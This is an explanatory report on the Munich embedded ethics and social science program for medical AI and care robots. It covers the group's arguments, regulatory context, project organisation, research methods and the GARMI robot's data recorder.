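# Embedded ethics in medical AI: the Munich program and its lessons for practice

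## What embedded ethics is and why the Munich group proposed it

In embedded ethics, ethicists work inside a technology's development team from the first plans until the product is in use. They attend the team's regular meetings, learn how the system works, point out choices that could harm or wrong someone, and think through the options with the engineers. A group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) has been developing the approach since 2019, mainly for medical AI, and now places social scientists in projects as well.

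Alena Buyx, a professor of medical ethics and one of the group's leaders, gave an example in a 2020 interview published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM), *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development*. Engineers in TUM's Geriatronics Initiative, a research program on robots for older people, were planning model flats that residents would share with robots. An open plan with few doors gives a robot room to move. The engineers had not explicitly considered that such a flat might upset people who are used to private rooms until this came up at a joint meeting. Buyx did not say whether the plans changed, so the example is evidence only that an issue surfaced early.

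*Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) is the group's fullest statement of the idea. It defines embedded ethics as "the ongoing practice of integrating ethics into the entire development process". It treats as an ethical issue any uncertainty or disagreement about what to do or how to understand an ethical concept, whether within the team, in the literature or in wider society. The work therefore covers a broad range of questions, including who benefits from a device, whether its training data is biased and which jobs it may replace. A team that consults an outside ethicist only when it senses trouble falls short of the paper's minimum standard for embedded ethics, because developers may not notice the trouble.

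### The problem the group set out to solve

A review that McLennan and colleagues cite found 84 documents setting out principles or guidelines for AI ethics. They came from public and private bodies and were converging on values familiar from medical ethics, such as beneficence and justice. But a developer trying to apply the principle of justice still has to decide whose data to train a system on and which errors to tolerate. Most developers have no systematic training in ethics, and few ethicists work in technology companies. McLennan and colleagues welcome ethics courses for engineers but doubt that they could make every developer competent to apply principles to hard cases.

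Timing was the other difficulty. Ethics committees often first assess a medical AI system when it reaches clinical trials, after the team has finished significant parts of development. At that point a committee can refuse the trial, but it can hardly ask the team to redesign the system.

Late review runs into one half of the Collingridge dilemma, a problem for regulators that David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know what it will do. Once its effects are visible, people have invested in it and depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

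In a chapter of Morley and Lawrence's *Novel Beings* (2022), Daniel Tigard, a philosopher who worked in the Munich group, proposed embedding as a solution. He calls it a "preparatory" mode of regulation. Roughly, his idea is that when an ethicist is there throughout, the team makes many small judgments while the design can still change, each with a little more knowledge than the last. The ethicist then does not have to pick one moment to pass judgment.

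Embedding deals with the part of the dilemma that falls inside a project. During development, a team can find out that older people dislike a robot's voice, but not what ten thousand care robots would do to nursing, because that becomes clear only with wide use, when the team may no longer exist. Tigard suggests only that embedding "may" overcome the dilemma. "Regulation" is also an odd word for embedding, since in the 2022 paper, which Tigard co-wrote, the group "eschews efforts at governing technological development" on the grounds that open dialogue with developers depends on avoiding them.

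### Three arguments for embedding ethics in medical AI

McLennan and colleagues offer arguments here, not results, and the arguments are of uneven strength.

The Munich group starts from what it sees as unique about medical AI. Machine-learning systems rely on correlations that may be hidden even from their developers, so a doctor may be unable to predict an output or explain it to a patient, and may have to share clinical responsibility with a machine. Many of the patients are also vulnerable. These are good reasons to take care with medical AI, but weaker reasons for embedding ethicists in particular, because an ethicist cannot see into a neural network any better than the people who built it. Machine learning is also just as opaque in a bank, and the group itself calls its framework "widely applicable".

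The Munich group's own example of harm is an algorithm, affecting millions of patients, that showed significant racial bias. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the bias in *Science* in 2019, traced it to the designers' use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs, so this harm did not depend on opacity either. Somebody could have questioned that choice at the planning stage, when the Munich group wants an ethicist to be present. The example supports early involvement in any field, and medicine is a sensible place to begin because the stakes are high.

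The argument about principles answers Brent Mittelstadt, who wrote in 2019 that AI development lacks four things:

- common aims and fiduciary duties (duties to put another person's interests first)
- a professional history with its own norms
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- robust legal and professional accountability

McLennan and colleagues accept this for AI in general, but they think the problem is smaller in medical AI because ethicists can bring the aims and values of medicine to developers early on. That covers perhaps half of Mittelstadt's list. Ethicists may well be able to pass on aims and norms this way, but not accountability, because an engineer who learns about a doctor's duties does not take them on by doing so. They also concede that AI ethics has no accepted set of proven methods, and the group published its own toolbox only in 2024. Their argument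 is also in some tension with the claim of uniqueness, because if AI is changing "the very nature of medicine", as they write, then medicine's existing values become a less reliable guide to it. They partly allow for this by treating the classic principles as a starting point that each project must adapt.

The paper's claim that there was little specific regulation of AI in medicine is now its most outdated. When the paper came out in January 2022, EU device law already applied to much medical software, but the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties phase in over several years. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, considers it settled that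 such devices fall under the high-risk rules. Their makers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and provide for human oversight.

They do not have to do so yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the new date for AI safety components in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Lawmakers cite delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need to comply, in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The device industry had asked to meet the high-risk requirements through device law alone, and MedTech Europe says in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it is disappointed medical devices got no exemption.

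A team that starts a medical AI project now can count on high-risk duties if it plans to sell a device in Europe after August 2028, but the exact list of duties is not settled. A new paragraph in the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the Commission to adopt further rules by 2 August 2027. These can limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. Device law is also being revised. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying it.

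The regulatory gap is therefore narrower than it was in 2022, and in Europe it is due to close in 2028. Embedding still has a role for two reasons. First, Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and embedded researchers do most of their work in that period. Second, the law leaves many questions open. For example, a duty to provide human oversight does not settle whether an older person's flat should have doors. McLennan and colleagues made this point with a comparison to hospitals, where regulation guides doctors but clinical ethicists still have plenty to do. This is a better argument for embedding than the regulatory gap, and it will still apply after 2028.

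### Other meanings of the term, and older approaches

"Embedded ethics" has at least two other meanings. In universities it refers to teaching ethics within computer science courses, often with philosophers as teachers. Avigail Ferdman of the Technion in Israel, who spoke at the Embedded EthiCS conference held by Harvard University (2023), wants such teaching to cultivate "moral attention and civic sensibility" in students. This teaching aims to shape students, whereas the Munich group wants to influence a particular device. The two overlap, because the Munich team also hopes to embed "a keen sensitivity within developers themselves", as it wrote in *Embedding ethics into every step of emerging technologies*, a blog post for bidt, the Bavarian institute that funded the pilot.

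Some computer scientists use "embedded ethics" to mean programming ethical principles into a machine so that its decisions follow them. The Munich group distinguishes its approach from this, but one of its seven projects, METHAD, built an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals. An ethicist embedded in that team was therefore also helping to put ethics into software.

The older research traditions are harder to separate from the Munich approach. ELSI research, which studies the ethical, legal and social implications of a science, began alongside the Human Genome Project and covers much the same questions. The main difference is that an ELSI project can run next to the science and publish its findings separately, while an embedded researcher takes part in the technical project. This difference does not always hold, because "embedded" ELSI research had already put social scientists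 into large nanotechnology programs. Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024) place their work in that tradition in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*.

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a framework for steering innovation through anticipation, reflection, inclusion and responsiveness. McLennan and colleagues say their aims closely resemble those of RRI, but they distinguish their approach in two ways. First, prominent accounts of RRI aim to improve the governance of innovation, while the Munich group works from the bottom up with developers. Second, one popular definition of RRI includes the acceptability of marketable products among its goals, while the group wants to keep ethics separate from efforts to make products acceptable. This is partly because they fear ethics washing, the use of ethical work to win acceptance without changing what is built. In their view, an ethicist should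 not assume that technology is the best answer to a social need.

At the 2026 conference of the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology (EASST), Gießler, Hirsbrunner and colleagues criticized the term embedded ethics as "conceptually underspecified" in *Interdisciplinarity for reflexive modernization*. They point out that people use it interchangeably with ELSI research, RRI and technology assessment. They propose keeping the term and defining it as a complementary form of collaboration.

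The 2022 comparison answers only part of this objection. Its argument holds against the versions of RRI that it describes, but is weaker against socio-technical integration research, an earlier approach in which social scientists and humanities scholars join laboratories and question researchers about their decisions as they make them. Willem and colleagues list that approach among their predecessors and grant that their own tools are not exclusive to embedded ethics. They claim that embedded ethics is distinctive because it offers practical normative guidance, based on empirical research, in every phase of a project. This is a real difference of emphasis, but not a new theory. Anyone judging a project would do better to ask whether an ethicist was there from the planning stage and advised the team on what it ought to do than to go by the label.

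### From pilot to hub

Willem and colleagues date the first pilot to 2019. The public proposal followed on 31 July 2020 in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with ethicists, a social scientist and the roboticist Sami Haddadin among its authors. Responsible Robotics, the pilot within the Geriatronics Initiative, ran from 2020 to 2024. The 2022 paper then made the longer case for medical AI and added nine points of guidance. By the end of 2024 the group counted seven projects:

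| Project | What the project worked on | What the embedded researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| DR-AI | Diagnostic tools for dermatology and radiology | Joined strategic discussions; studied the clinic and the team's own views |
| INTERVENE | Genetic risk scores for complex diseases | Advised the consortium; studied the implications of AI in genomics |
| NEUROTECH | Neurotechnology for memory loss, depression and pain | Followed the research on invasive and non-invasive devices |
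| BIOMAP | Biomarkers for atopic dermatitis and psoriasis | Examined patient grouping, large health datasets and predictive tools |
| Geriatronics Initiative | Robots for older people, including the humanoid GARMI | Studied ethical, social and legal questions through Responsible Robotics |
| METHAD | An algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in medical institutions | Helped choose the moral framework and the variables, in a team of four |
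| MedAIcine | Responsible design and use of AI in medical imaging | Joined two outside research projects, in radiology and dermatology |

The seven projects embedded ethics in different ways. In INTERVENE, the ethicists ran a work package in an international consortium. In METHAD, an ethicist helped build the product. MedAIcine was a project about responsible AI whose members then joined other teams. All seven were research projects, so they provide little evidence of how embedding would work in a company with a launch date.

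The group has renamed its approach embedded ethics and social science, to give empirical social research equal weight with ethical analysis. The 2022 paper had already counted sociologists and anthropologists among suitable embedded researchers. Fiske (2024), in *Experiences from embedding ethics in health AI*, still called the group's base the Munich Embedded Ethics Lab. It is now the Munich Embedded Ethics and Social Science Hub, which the medical ethics institute and the department of science, technology and society at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) run together. TUM's *Embedded Ethics* lists Buyx, Stuart McLennan, Amelia Fiske and Ruth Müller as the hub's steering board. All four co-wrote the 2020 proposal, the 2022 paper and the 2024 toolbox, so the people who designed the approach have also supplied much of the published evidence on how it works.

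## Setting up the collaboration: role, authority, expertise and funding

Before an embedded researcher goes to a first meeting, somebody has to decide what the job is, who makes the final decisions, what the researcher must know and who pays. McLennan and colleagues give nine points of guidance, which in shortened form are:

1. Anticipate, identify and address ethical issues that arise during development.
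2. Work on these issues together with the development team, as a continuing process.
3. Hold regular exchanges, formal or informal, between ethicists and technical staff.
4. Make explicit which ethical theories an analysis relies on.
5. Justify those theories, and the positions that follow from them, by the project's specific goals.
6. Establish at the beginning who makes decisions in the team.
7. Look for ways to report the ethical analysis openly, within the limits of confidentiality and intellectual property.
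8. Find people who are expert in ethical analysis, can apply it in practice, and have a basic understanding of the technology and the clinical field.
9. Give participants opportunities to acquire the knowledge they lack, before and during the project.

The first two points restate the aims of embedded ethics, and the other seven are things a project leader can arrange. The list does not describe the researcher's job or identify a source of funding, and later projects had difficulty with both.

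### Where to place the ethicist

McLennan and colleagues call it the gold standard to have one or more ethicists as members of the development team. Their example is Jeantine Lunshof, a philosopher at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where engineers build technology inspired by biology. She attends lab meetings, co-writes papers and helps draft research protocols. In the Wyss Institute's interview *Jeantine Lunshof on Collaborative Ethics*, she says she reads up on a team's science before joining its discussions. She also holds weekly office hours, which have sometimes lasted more than three hours.

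Lunshof is a good example of an ethicist who works among scientists, but she does not belong to a single team. In principle anyone at the institute can ask for her help, though she says she could not keep up if everyone did. She had already worked with the geneticist George Church since 2006 when she formally joined the institute in 2019, so a project that hires a newcomer should not expect the same access in the first few months. Lunshof studies the science but does not study the scientists she works with, whereas the Munich researchers also observe and interview their own colleagues. A project leader who wants the Munich version should tell the engineers about the observation and interviews before they agree to it.

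A cheaper arrangement is for an ethicist employed elsewhere to join the team's development meetings, in person or online. McLennan and colleagues accept this when money is short, provided the meetings are regular and start at the beginning of development. But the ethicist misses whatever happens between meetings. Willem and colleagues recommend working in the same place as the team when possible, partly because it gives the researcher chances to talk to people individually. In these conversations, an engineer may mention a doubt that they would not raise in front of their supervisor.

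A large program can combine several arrangements. In *Bioethics in a Neural Engineering Lab*, Sara Goering's ethics group at a US research center describes a range of roles, some part-time. In the most embedded role, a full-time philosophy research assistant had a desk in the biorobotics lab, helped run experiments and co-wrote most of the lab's papers.

Calling in an outside ethicist only when developers notice a problem does not meet the group's minimum standard. McLennan and colleagues object that such consultations, like those prompted by social or legal pressure, do not build developers' own ability to reason about ethics. The team was less strict early in the Responsible Robotics project, when it conceded in a blog post for bidt that limited money might force projects to settle for lighter forms such as external consultations. An ethicist on call is still better than none, and hospital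 ethicists, whom McLennan and colleagues take as one of their models, often work this way.

### Why the role has to be in writing

Willem and colleagues report that technical team members often want the embedded researcher to act as an ethics board and judge whether the team's research is ethical. But a board's approval has value because its members do not belong to the project. An embedded researcher who approved the team's studies would be judging colleagues, and sometimes work the researcher had helped design. Willem and colleagues give a more practical reason for limiting the role, which is that the researcher needs time for focused research.

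They therefore want the researcher to write a project plan at the start, including the methods, and to discuss it with the engineers and clinicians to identify conflicting expectations early. The plan can include ad hoc advice. McLennan and colleagues also expect ethicists to help a team work with review boards, so a good plan would distinguish between helping with an application and approving it.

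Others who have done this work describe similar confusion. Lunshof stresses that she is not part of a review board. In *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, Tigard (2025) recalls telling developers, "We're not here to police you". In *The challenges of being an in-house AI ethicist*, Burema (2025) names ambiguous objectives as one of three challenges she faced as an in-house AI ethicist at an academic institution.

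The opposite danger is that everyone else stops thinking about ethics because there is a specialist on the team. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025), a paper from 4D PICTURE, a European project with embedded ethicists, argues that ethics has to be a shared responsibility. The ethicists can make colleagues aware of ethical questions, but they cannot be the only ones to judge the research and the tools. The project's researchers tried this with environmental sustainability. They ran a session on it at a project meeting, then asked each work package team to present at the next meeting how it would address the subject in its own work.

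Nobody can settle the role completely in advance. Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024) write in *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice* that the members of Responsible Robotics had to work out their roles along the way. In 2022, for instance, the Geriatronics Initiative invited the project's ethicists and social scientists to exhibit at a trade fair in Munich, where they were treated as the representatives of ethics or society. They accepted this because it made ethical questions more visible, and they also asked companies about ethics for their own research. A strict job description might have ruled that out. It seems best to fix the limits of the job and the working hours at the start, but leave the activities open and set a date for reviewing them.

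### Who decides, and how to handle disagreement

McLennan and colleagues describe two ways to organize decisions without choosing between them. In one, modeled on hospital ethics, the ethicist advises and the lead developer remains responsible for the decision. In the other, the team shares decisions more evenly.

Lunshof works in the first way. She can advise, but the scientists make the final decisions. This keeps it clear who is responsible for the product, and engineers may be more willing to talk because the ethicist cannot stop their project. But a lead developer can ignore the advice. McLennan and colleagues warn that where there is a lot of money and a steep hierarchy, people may make vital decisions without properly considering the ethics, or use the arrangement to avoid responsibility.

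Sharing decisions gives the ethicist more influence but also makes them partly responsible for technical and commercial trade-offs they may not be competent to judge. It probably works best in small teams such as METHAD, whose four members chose their algorithm's moral framework together. The advisory model is more realistic for most medical AI projects, since the law will hold the device's maker responsible anyway.

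A project leader can still give an adviser more influence by having the team report how it handled ethical issues. In point 7, McLennan and colleagues write that the report would ideally cover the main issues, the theory and reasoning behind each course of action, the relevant disagreements and anything left unresolved. A lead developer who has to record why they rejected advice will at least have to consider it. Confidentiality rules limit what the report can contain, so the partners should agree before work starts what the embedded researcher may publish and who may check the text.

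Points 4 and 5 help when people disagree. Suppose engineers want a care robot to record everything it sees. An ethicist who weighs total benefits and harms may accept this for safety, while one who starts from a resident's right to privacy may not. If the ethicist names the theory and explains why it suits the project, the engineers can see which premise they are disputing.

McLennan and colleagues also recommend a process for disagreements between developers and ethicists, but do not describe one. It has to address the risk that the team overrules its ethicist without listening and the industry's fear that ethics will delay development. It should at least name who hears a dispute and set a deadline. The 4D PICTURE researchers add that a team should decide in advance who is best placed to mediate between disciplines, which is not always the project leader. Breuer and colleagues put more weight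 on trust, which they say allowed the members of Responsible Robotics to criticize each other's work as well as support it. That trust took a long time to develop, so a team most needs a procedure in its first months.

The protocol for meetings is easier to write. McLennan and colleagues want it to state how often, when and where the ethicists and developers will meet and who will attend, and they want the arrangement reviewed periodically. According to the team's post for bidt, how much attention many developers give to ethics depends on their time and technical tasks. A fixed slot at least makes the meeting harder to drop near a deadline.

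### What the researcher needs to know

An embedded researcher can learn ethical analysis through a degree in ethics or a field such as science and technology studies (STS), the social science of how people make and use science and technology. McLennan and colleagues also expect basic knowledge of machine learning or robot design, and of the clinical field where people will use the device. The researcher has to follow a technical discussion well enough to notice when a choice matters, but does not have to be able to build the system.

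Few people start with all of this. McLennan and colleagues suggest internships and dual-training programs, especially for junior researchers. Lunshof qualified as a nurse and did more than ten years of clinical work, which a short course can't replace. In Responsible Robotics, most members apart from the medical ethicists knew little about healthcare at first. Breuer and colleagues report that a considerable part of the project's effort went into learning how healthcare workers do their jobs and what they think. It is easy to overlook this work when planning a project, and a team may hire an ethicist to talk to engineers and then find that neither knows what happens on a ward.

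Law deserves more attention than it got in 2022, when McLennan and colleagues did not include it among their examples of suitable backgrounds. In Responsible Robotics, legal scholars from the University of Vienna moved the group's discussion from the philosophy of responsibility to the more immediate question of how to hold someone accountable if a robot causes harm. A team that plans to sell a device in Europe will probably need a legal scholar.

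Much of Willem and colleagues' toolbox consists of social research methods, such as interviews, observation and focus groups. They advise researchers without training in these methods not to use them, because the results will be poor. When a researcher interviews a colleague, for example, the two share assumptions and have to go on working together, so the colleague may leave out what seems obvious or is awkward to discuss. A trained interviewer notices the gap and asks for more, or knows when to leave it alone. Somebody without training may take the silence for agreement and report that the engineers have no concerns.

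People can get some of this training during a project. Before Responsible Robotics ran its focus groups, members from law, ethics, robotics and STS took a workshop on the method, and the STS researchers then guided the study. A workshop like this may prepare someone to take part under guidance, but probably not to lead a study.

All this makes hiring harder than it looked in 2022. McLennan and colleagues thought that a project would often have only one embedded ethicist. Now that the approach includes social research, that person would need training in both ethics and social research, plus a working knowledge of the technology and the clinic. A project with one post should choose methods that suit the person it can find.

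### Who pays

In 2022 McLennan and colleagues left open who would pay embedded ethicists. They imagined public money for academic pilots and expected that industry might resist at first. They were hopeful about companies because large technology firms were already hiring ethicists and firms have a financial reason to avoid harmful products. But they conceded that embedded ethics had yet to prove its financial value. A company that hires an ethicist may also still reject unwelcome advice. McLennan and colleagues cited the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a case of extreme differences in power.

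Tigard now presents embedded ethics to companies as a competitive advantage that helps them avoid redesigns and user backlash. He gives no figures to support this sales argument. In its post for bidt, the team advised some caution about ethics funding from the sector that ethicists often scrutinize.

After seven projects, Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project, depending on its scope. They acknowledge that many projects cannot afford this, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, and they call on funders to accept the cost in grant applications. They suggest that poorer projects embed a researcher only in selected phases and limit the themes.

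This differs from the cheaper option of 2022. An outside ethicist who joins regular meetings follows the whole project, but only for a few hours at a time. A researcher embedded for one phase can study that phase closely but will miss problems that arise in the others. If the main purpose is to catch what developers overlook, regular meetings are the better use of a small budget. If a project embeds a researcher only for some phases, planning should be one of them, because changes are easiest to make then. Lunshof's experience supports this, since her role is largest early on and shrinks as a technology approaches the market and other professionals join.

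### How Responsible Robotics organized itself

Responsible Robotics had better conditions than most projects will have. Its grant from bidt was divided equally among the chairs in STS, medical ethics and robotics at TUM and law in Vienna. As Breuer and colleagues point out, the embedded researchers did not depend on the Geriatronics Initiative for money, and none of the disciplines depended on another.

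Responsible Robotics was financially but not organizationally independent of its host. TUM's robotics institute had launched the Geriatronics Initiative and was also one of the four partners that led Responsible Robotics, so the host had a say in the project that studied it. This made access easier, but it is also a reason for some caution when the partners report that the collaboration went well.

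The grant also paid two roboticists from the Geriatronics Initiative, who were full members of Responsible Robotics and acted as go-betweens. Other projects could copy this arrangement, because engineers have little time for ethics and the ethics budget paid for some of that time. Breuer and colleagues saw the clearest effects on the project's own technical researchers, who learned social research methods and, by the team's own account, became more open to users' concerns. The effects were weaker on the rest of the host team, which had 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers under six principal investigators. Each of the four partners in Responsible Robotics supplied one or two people for the daily work, so even this well-staffed project had at most eight.

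The members of Responsible Robotics met weekly, and the entire team met every quarter. The embedded researchers also went to the host's planning and progress meetings, where they joined discussions, presented their research and got feedback. Attending the host's meetings is a sensible way to follow point 3, because it uses time the engineers have already set aside.

Responsible Robotics joined the Geriatronics Initiative two years after its launch in 2018, which was late by the group's own standard, and missed the first formative stage. Breuer and colleagues see some advantage in this timing, because the engineers were working on the first prototype of GARMI, which gave everyone something concrete to discuss while the design could still change. But the Initiative had already decided to use robots to support older people, and McLennan and colleagues had wanted ethicists to be free to question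 that kind of choice.

Breuer and colleagues explain that their most ambitious joint study, on the design of GARMI, continued after the funding ended. They had needed the earlier years of small joint activities to build enough trust for it. They date the project from 2020 to 2024, while the funder's project page, bidt's *RESPONSIBLE ROBOTICS (RR-AI)*, gives 30 June 2023 as the latest completion date. A funder who wants this kind of result should expect to pay for more than three years.

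Breuer and colleagues write that even small collaborations took considerable effort and became harder for the doctoral researchers to take on as their doctorates advanced, because a degree depends on knowledge and skills in one's own discipline. Joint work was extra, and universities did not always recognize or reward it. The problem continues after the doctorate. Lunshof notes that philosophy departments have no established job for someone who works in a lab, and that chemistry departments have none for a philosopher. Breuer and colleagues want universities to change how they evaluate such careers. Until then, a supervisor can at least agree with each doctoral researcher at the start which joint papers will count toward the thesis and how many hours a week they can be expected to work for the host project.

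## Doing the work: methods, working habits and two examples

Once a project has hired an embedded researcher and agreed on the role, the researcher has to decide how to spend the time. Willem and colleagues divide a project into three stages and offer nine methods. They do not assign every method to a stage, and some are useful in more than one, but their cases suggest roughly this order:

| Stage | Method | What it finds out | How the result reaches the developers |
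|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Literature review | Problems that others have already identified | Team discussion |
| Preparation | Stakeholder analysis | Who has an interest in the project, and where interests conflict | Workshops, group discussion or individual feedback |
| Development | Ethnography | How the team works and where it makes the choices that matter | Regular meetings and workshops |
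| Development | Peer-to-peer interviews | Values and pressures that team members take for granted | Workshops on the assumptions that emerge |
| Development | Focus groups | What future users and the public think of a concrete scenario | Suggestions for the design |
| Development | Interviews with affected groups and outside experts | Experience that the literature lacks | Recommendations |
| Development | Bias analysis | Which people and which variables the data leaves out | A short presentation at a project meeting |
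| Development and evaluation | Workshops | How the team wants to deal with a problem | Documents and agreements that the team itself produces |
| Evaluation | Joint publication | Which limitations the team will state in print | Co-written papers for technical and medical readers |

### Preparation

Before development starts, the researcher learns what the project is for, reads about similar technology and works out who has a stake in the project. By the end of this stage there should be a literature review, a map of stakeholders and the project plan that defines the researcher's role.

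A literature review gives everyone the same starting knowledge, and discussing it gives them a chance to question the project's goals while they are still easy to change. The DR-AI and BIOMAP teams also published their reviews in dermatology journals, where clinicians outside the projects could read them.

In a stakeholder analysis, the researcher considers what patients, doctors, companies and the scientists want from the project, and who depends on whom. For instance, a patient group may want a tool whose results a doctor can explain, while a company wants one it can sell soon. The first analysis is only a guess about where people will disagree, so the researcher checks it through interviews or observation before taking it to the team.

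Willem and colleagues warn that some of this work may need repeating once the project is approved. The researcher may also be unpaid while the team writes its proposal, so a department that wants embedded ethics in its grant applications may have to pay for those weeks itself.

### Development

During development, the researcher follows the team's work, gives structured feedback and agrees with the team on what to change. By the end of this stage, the team should have an overview of the project's ethical and social issues and a way to deal with those that could cause harm.

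Much of this work starts with ethnography, which means spending time with the team, taking notes and asking why people do things the way they do. In NEUROTECH, the embedded researchers studied the relationships between neuroscientists and their patients. They found gaps in how people understood the end of a brain implant trial, when a patient may go home with a device in their head that somebody has to maintain or remove. The researchers concluded that such trials need exit plans, and they identified who should help to write them. This need would be easy to miss from reading a study protocol alone, because a protocol deals mainly with the study itself. Willem and colleagues do not report whether any trial adopted an exit plan.

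In a peer-to-peer interview, the researcher asks a colleague how they came to their subject, how they organize their work, what pressures shape it and what they think it is for. The interviews in the Geriatronics Initiative showed that engineers shared certain ideas about what healthcare is like, which led them to favor some kinds of robot over others. The embedded researchers responded by bringing engineers and healthcare workers together in workshops.

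Focus groups and interviews bring in people from outside the team. Most people have never used a care robot and find it hard to form an opinion about one, so the researchers describe a scenario based on what the lab is building. Nursing students in the Geriatronics focus groups suggested uses for the technology that the team had not thought of. In BIOMAP, the interviewees included patient representatives, data analysts and people from drug companies. The results inform policy recommendations, which influence a device more slowly than a comment at a meeting does.

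A bias analysis begins by comparing the people in a dataset with the people doctors will use the model on. The researcher also looks for variables that nobody thought to collect. METHAD's algorithm, for example, would give bad advice if it considered only the years of life a treatment adds, so the team included the patient's likely quality of life afterward. Willem and colleagues prefer to list too many variables, because deleting one later does less harm than leaving out one that matters. This is reasonable, but doctors have to enter every extra variable and hospitals have to protect it.

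The team still has to use its findings to reach a decision. For this, Willem and colleagues suggest wide reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy. People compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles and background knowledge, and revise any of these until they fit together.

Workshops suit this work and can last from two hours to a whole day. In DR-AI, the embedded researchers based theirs partly on the model card, a short document in which developers state what a model is for, what it is not for and what might affect its results. The discussions helped the team write the limitations section of a paper on classifying skin lesions, and they added a model card as an appendix. Other computer scientists can now check how the model performs for different groups before they reuse it. This improved documentation is the most tangible result among the shorter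 cases, though Willem and colleagues do not claim that the model itself improved.

### Evaluation and publication

In the last stage, the embedded researcher checks what the team did about the issues it found, makes sure that publications state the product's limitations, and organizes discussions with outsiders. Keeping a running list of issues during development helps, because people forget what they agreed. The researcher leads this evaluation and so partly judges the effect of their own advice.

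Willem and colleagues recommend writing some papers jointly with engineers and clinicians, and other papers for specialists in ethics or social science. A joint paper can reach engineers who don't read ethics journals. It also requires the engineers who co-write it to endorse a description of their product's limits.

### Working habits

Tigard, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Toward best practices in embedded ethics*, drew lessons for working together from Responsible Robotics. Willem and colleagues summarize them as five practices, and there is a difficulty behind each:

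- Agree on key terms early. To an engineer, "bias" can mean a parameter in a neural network, while an ethicist usually means unfair treatment. Two people can use the word for some time before they notice.
- Adapt to each other's pace and culture. Developers are often short of time, and ethical reflection is slow. The embedded researcher has to plan flexibly and find moments when the team can stop to think.
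- Include everyone in the ethical discussion. Otherwise, as a participant in a seminar that Tigard describes put it, "the rest of us don't need to know about that stuff". Taking part is also how developers get better at it.
- Balance concrete and abstract questions. Engineers want to know what to do about this robot, while the ethicist may be writing a paper on the nature of responsibility. Concrete examples keep the engineers interested, but the team should leave some time for theory.
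- Keep confidences. Companies and labs worry about trade secrets and will not speak openly to someone who might publish them.

Tigard and colleagues offer their suggestions as reflections in a brief discussion paper, so the evidence for them is one team's experience. The suggestions are sensible and take little effort to try. The advice on confidentiality is the hardest to follow, because an embedded researcher's most useful finding may be one the company wants to keep confidential.

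The group's other paper on Responsible Robotics, *Embedded Ethics and the "Soft Impacts" of Technology* (Tigard, Braun and colleagues, 2024), is about what the team should look for. It uses "soft impacts" to mean the qualitative effects of a technology, which people may not notice at first. For example, the latest version of the Garmi robot can bring a patient a drink, according to TUM's *Researchers present new Garmi* (2026). If it does this all day, a nurse has fewer reasons to look in, and an older person may lose some of the few conversations they have. A safety test would not detect this change, and some people might even prefer it.

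Tigard and colleagues argue that attention to soft impacts may benefit developers as well as users by making developers more sensitive to the social side of their work. They concede that confirming this would take substantial long-term studies, but write that the mere prospect of greater sensitivity can encourage others to adopt embedded ethics. That prospect is a fair reason to try the approach, but a funder who wants to know whether developers change will have to pay for those studies.

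### The GARMI data recorder

GARMI's data recorder is the clearest case in which embedded researchers helped to add a feature to a robot. According to *Responsible Robotics*, an account by TUM's robotics institute, MIRMI, the starting question was who is responsible if a care robot injures a patient. It might be the caregiver, the doctor who prescribed the treatment or a programmer whose code contained an error.

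The project's legal scholars turned this into a question of who is accountable for a particular accident. Breuer and colleagues explain that answering it requires reconstructing what happened, which requires stored data. The engineers therefore proposed a recorder.

The social scientists added that accountability is a relationship between people, in this case programmers, nurses, older users and accident investigators. If only engineers can read the recorder, a nurse under suspicion has to rely on the interpretation of an engineer who may also be under suspicion. The team concluded that people without technical training should be able to understand the data, so the recorder came with a display that shows the forces between robot and patient in a virtual environment. MIRMI has developed an example for rehabilitation.

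In *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics*, Skerlj, Braun and colleagues (2023) turned the analysis into four technical requirements and built the recorder to meet them. They also wanted it to comply with EU medical device and data protection law. Breuer and colleagues write that the recorder keeps data secure, stores as little as possible, gives an accurate account of events and presents it intuitively. But in TUM's *Robotics in nursing care*, team member Maximilian Braun says, "We record all interactions with the robot". Both statements can be true if the recorder runs constantly but saves only a few kinds of data. A care home would still have to decide how long to keep the recordings and who may watch them.

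The idea of a recorder already existed. MIRMI's interview about the project attributes the term "ethical black box" to Marina Jirotka of Oxford University in 2017. The Munich team avoided the name because "black box" suggests something nobody can see into. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) had also set out a draft open standard for recording a robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions. An engineering team could have found the idea in that literature without an embedded researcher. The more distinctive contribution is the requirement that nurses and older people can follow the recording.

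The origin of that requirement is less clear. Breuer and colleagues connect it with focus groups that people from all four disciplines helped to design. In their abstract, Skerlj and colleagues instead credit interviews and ethnographic fieldwork, and do not mention focus groups.

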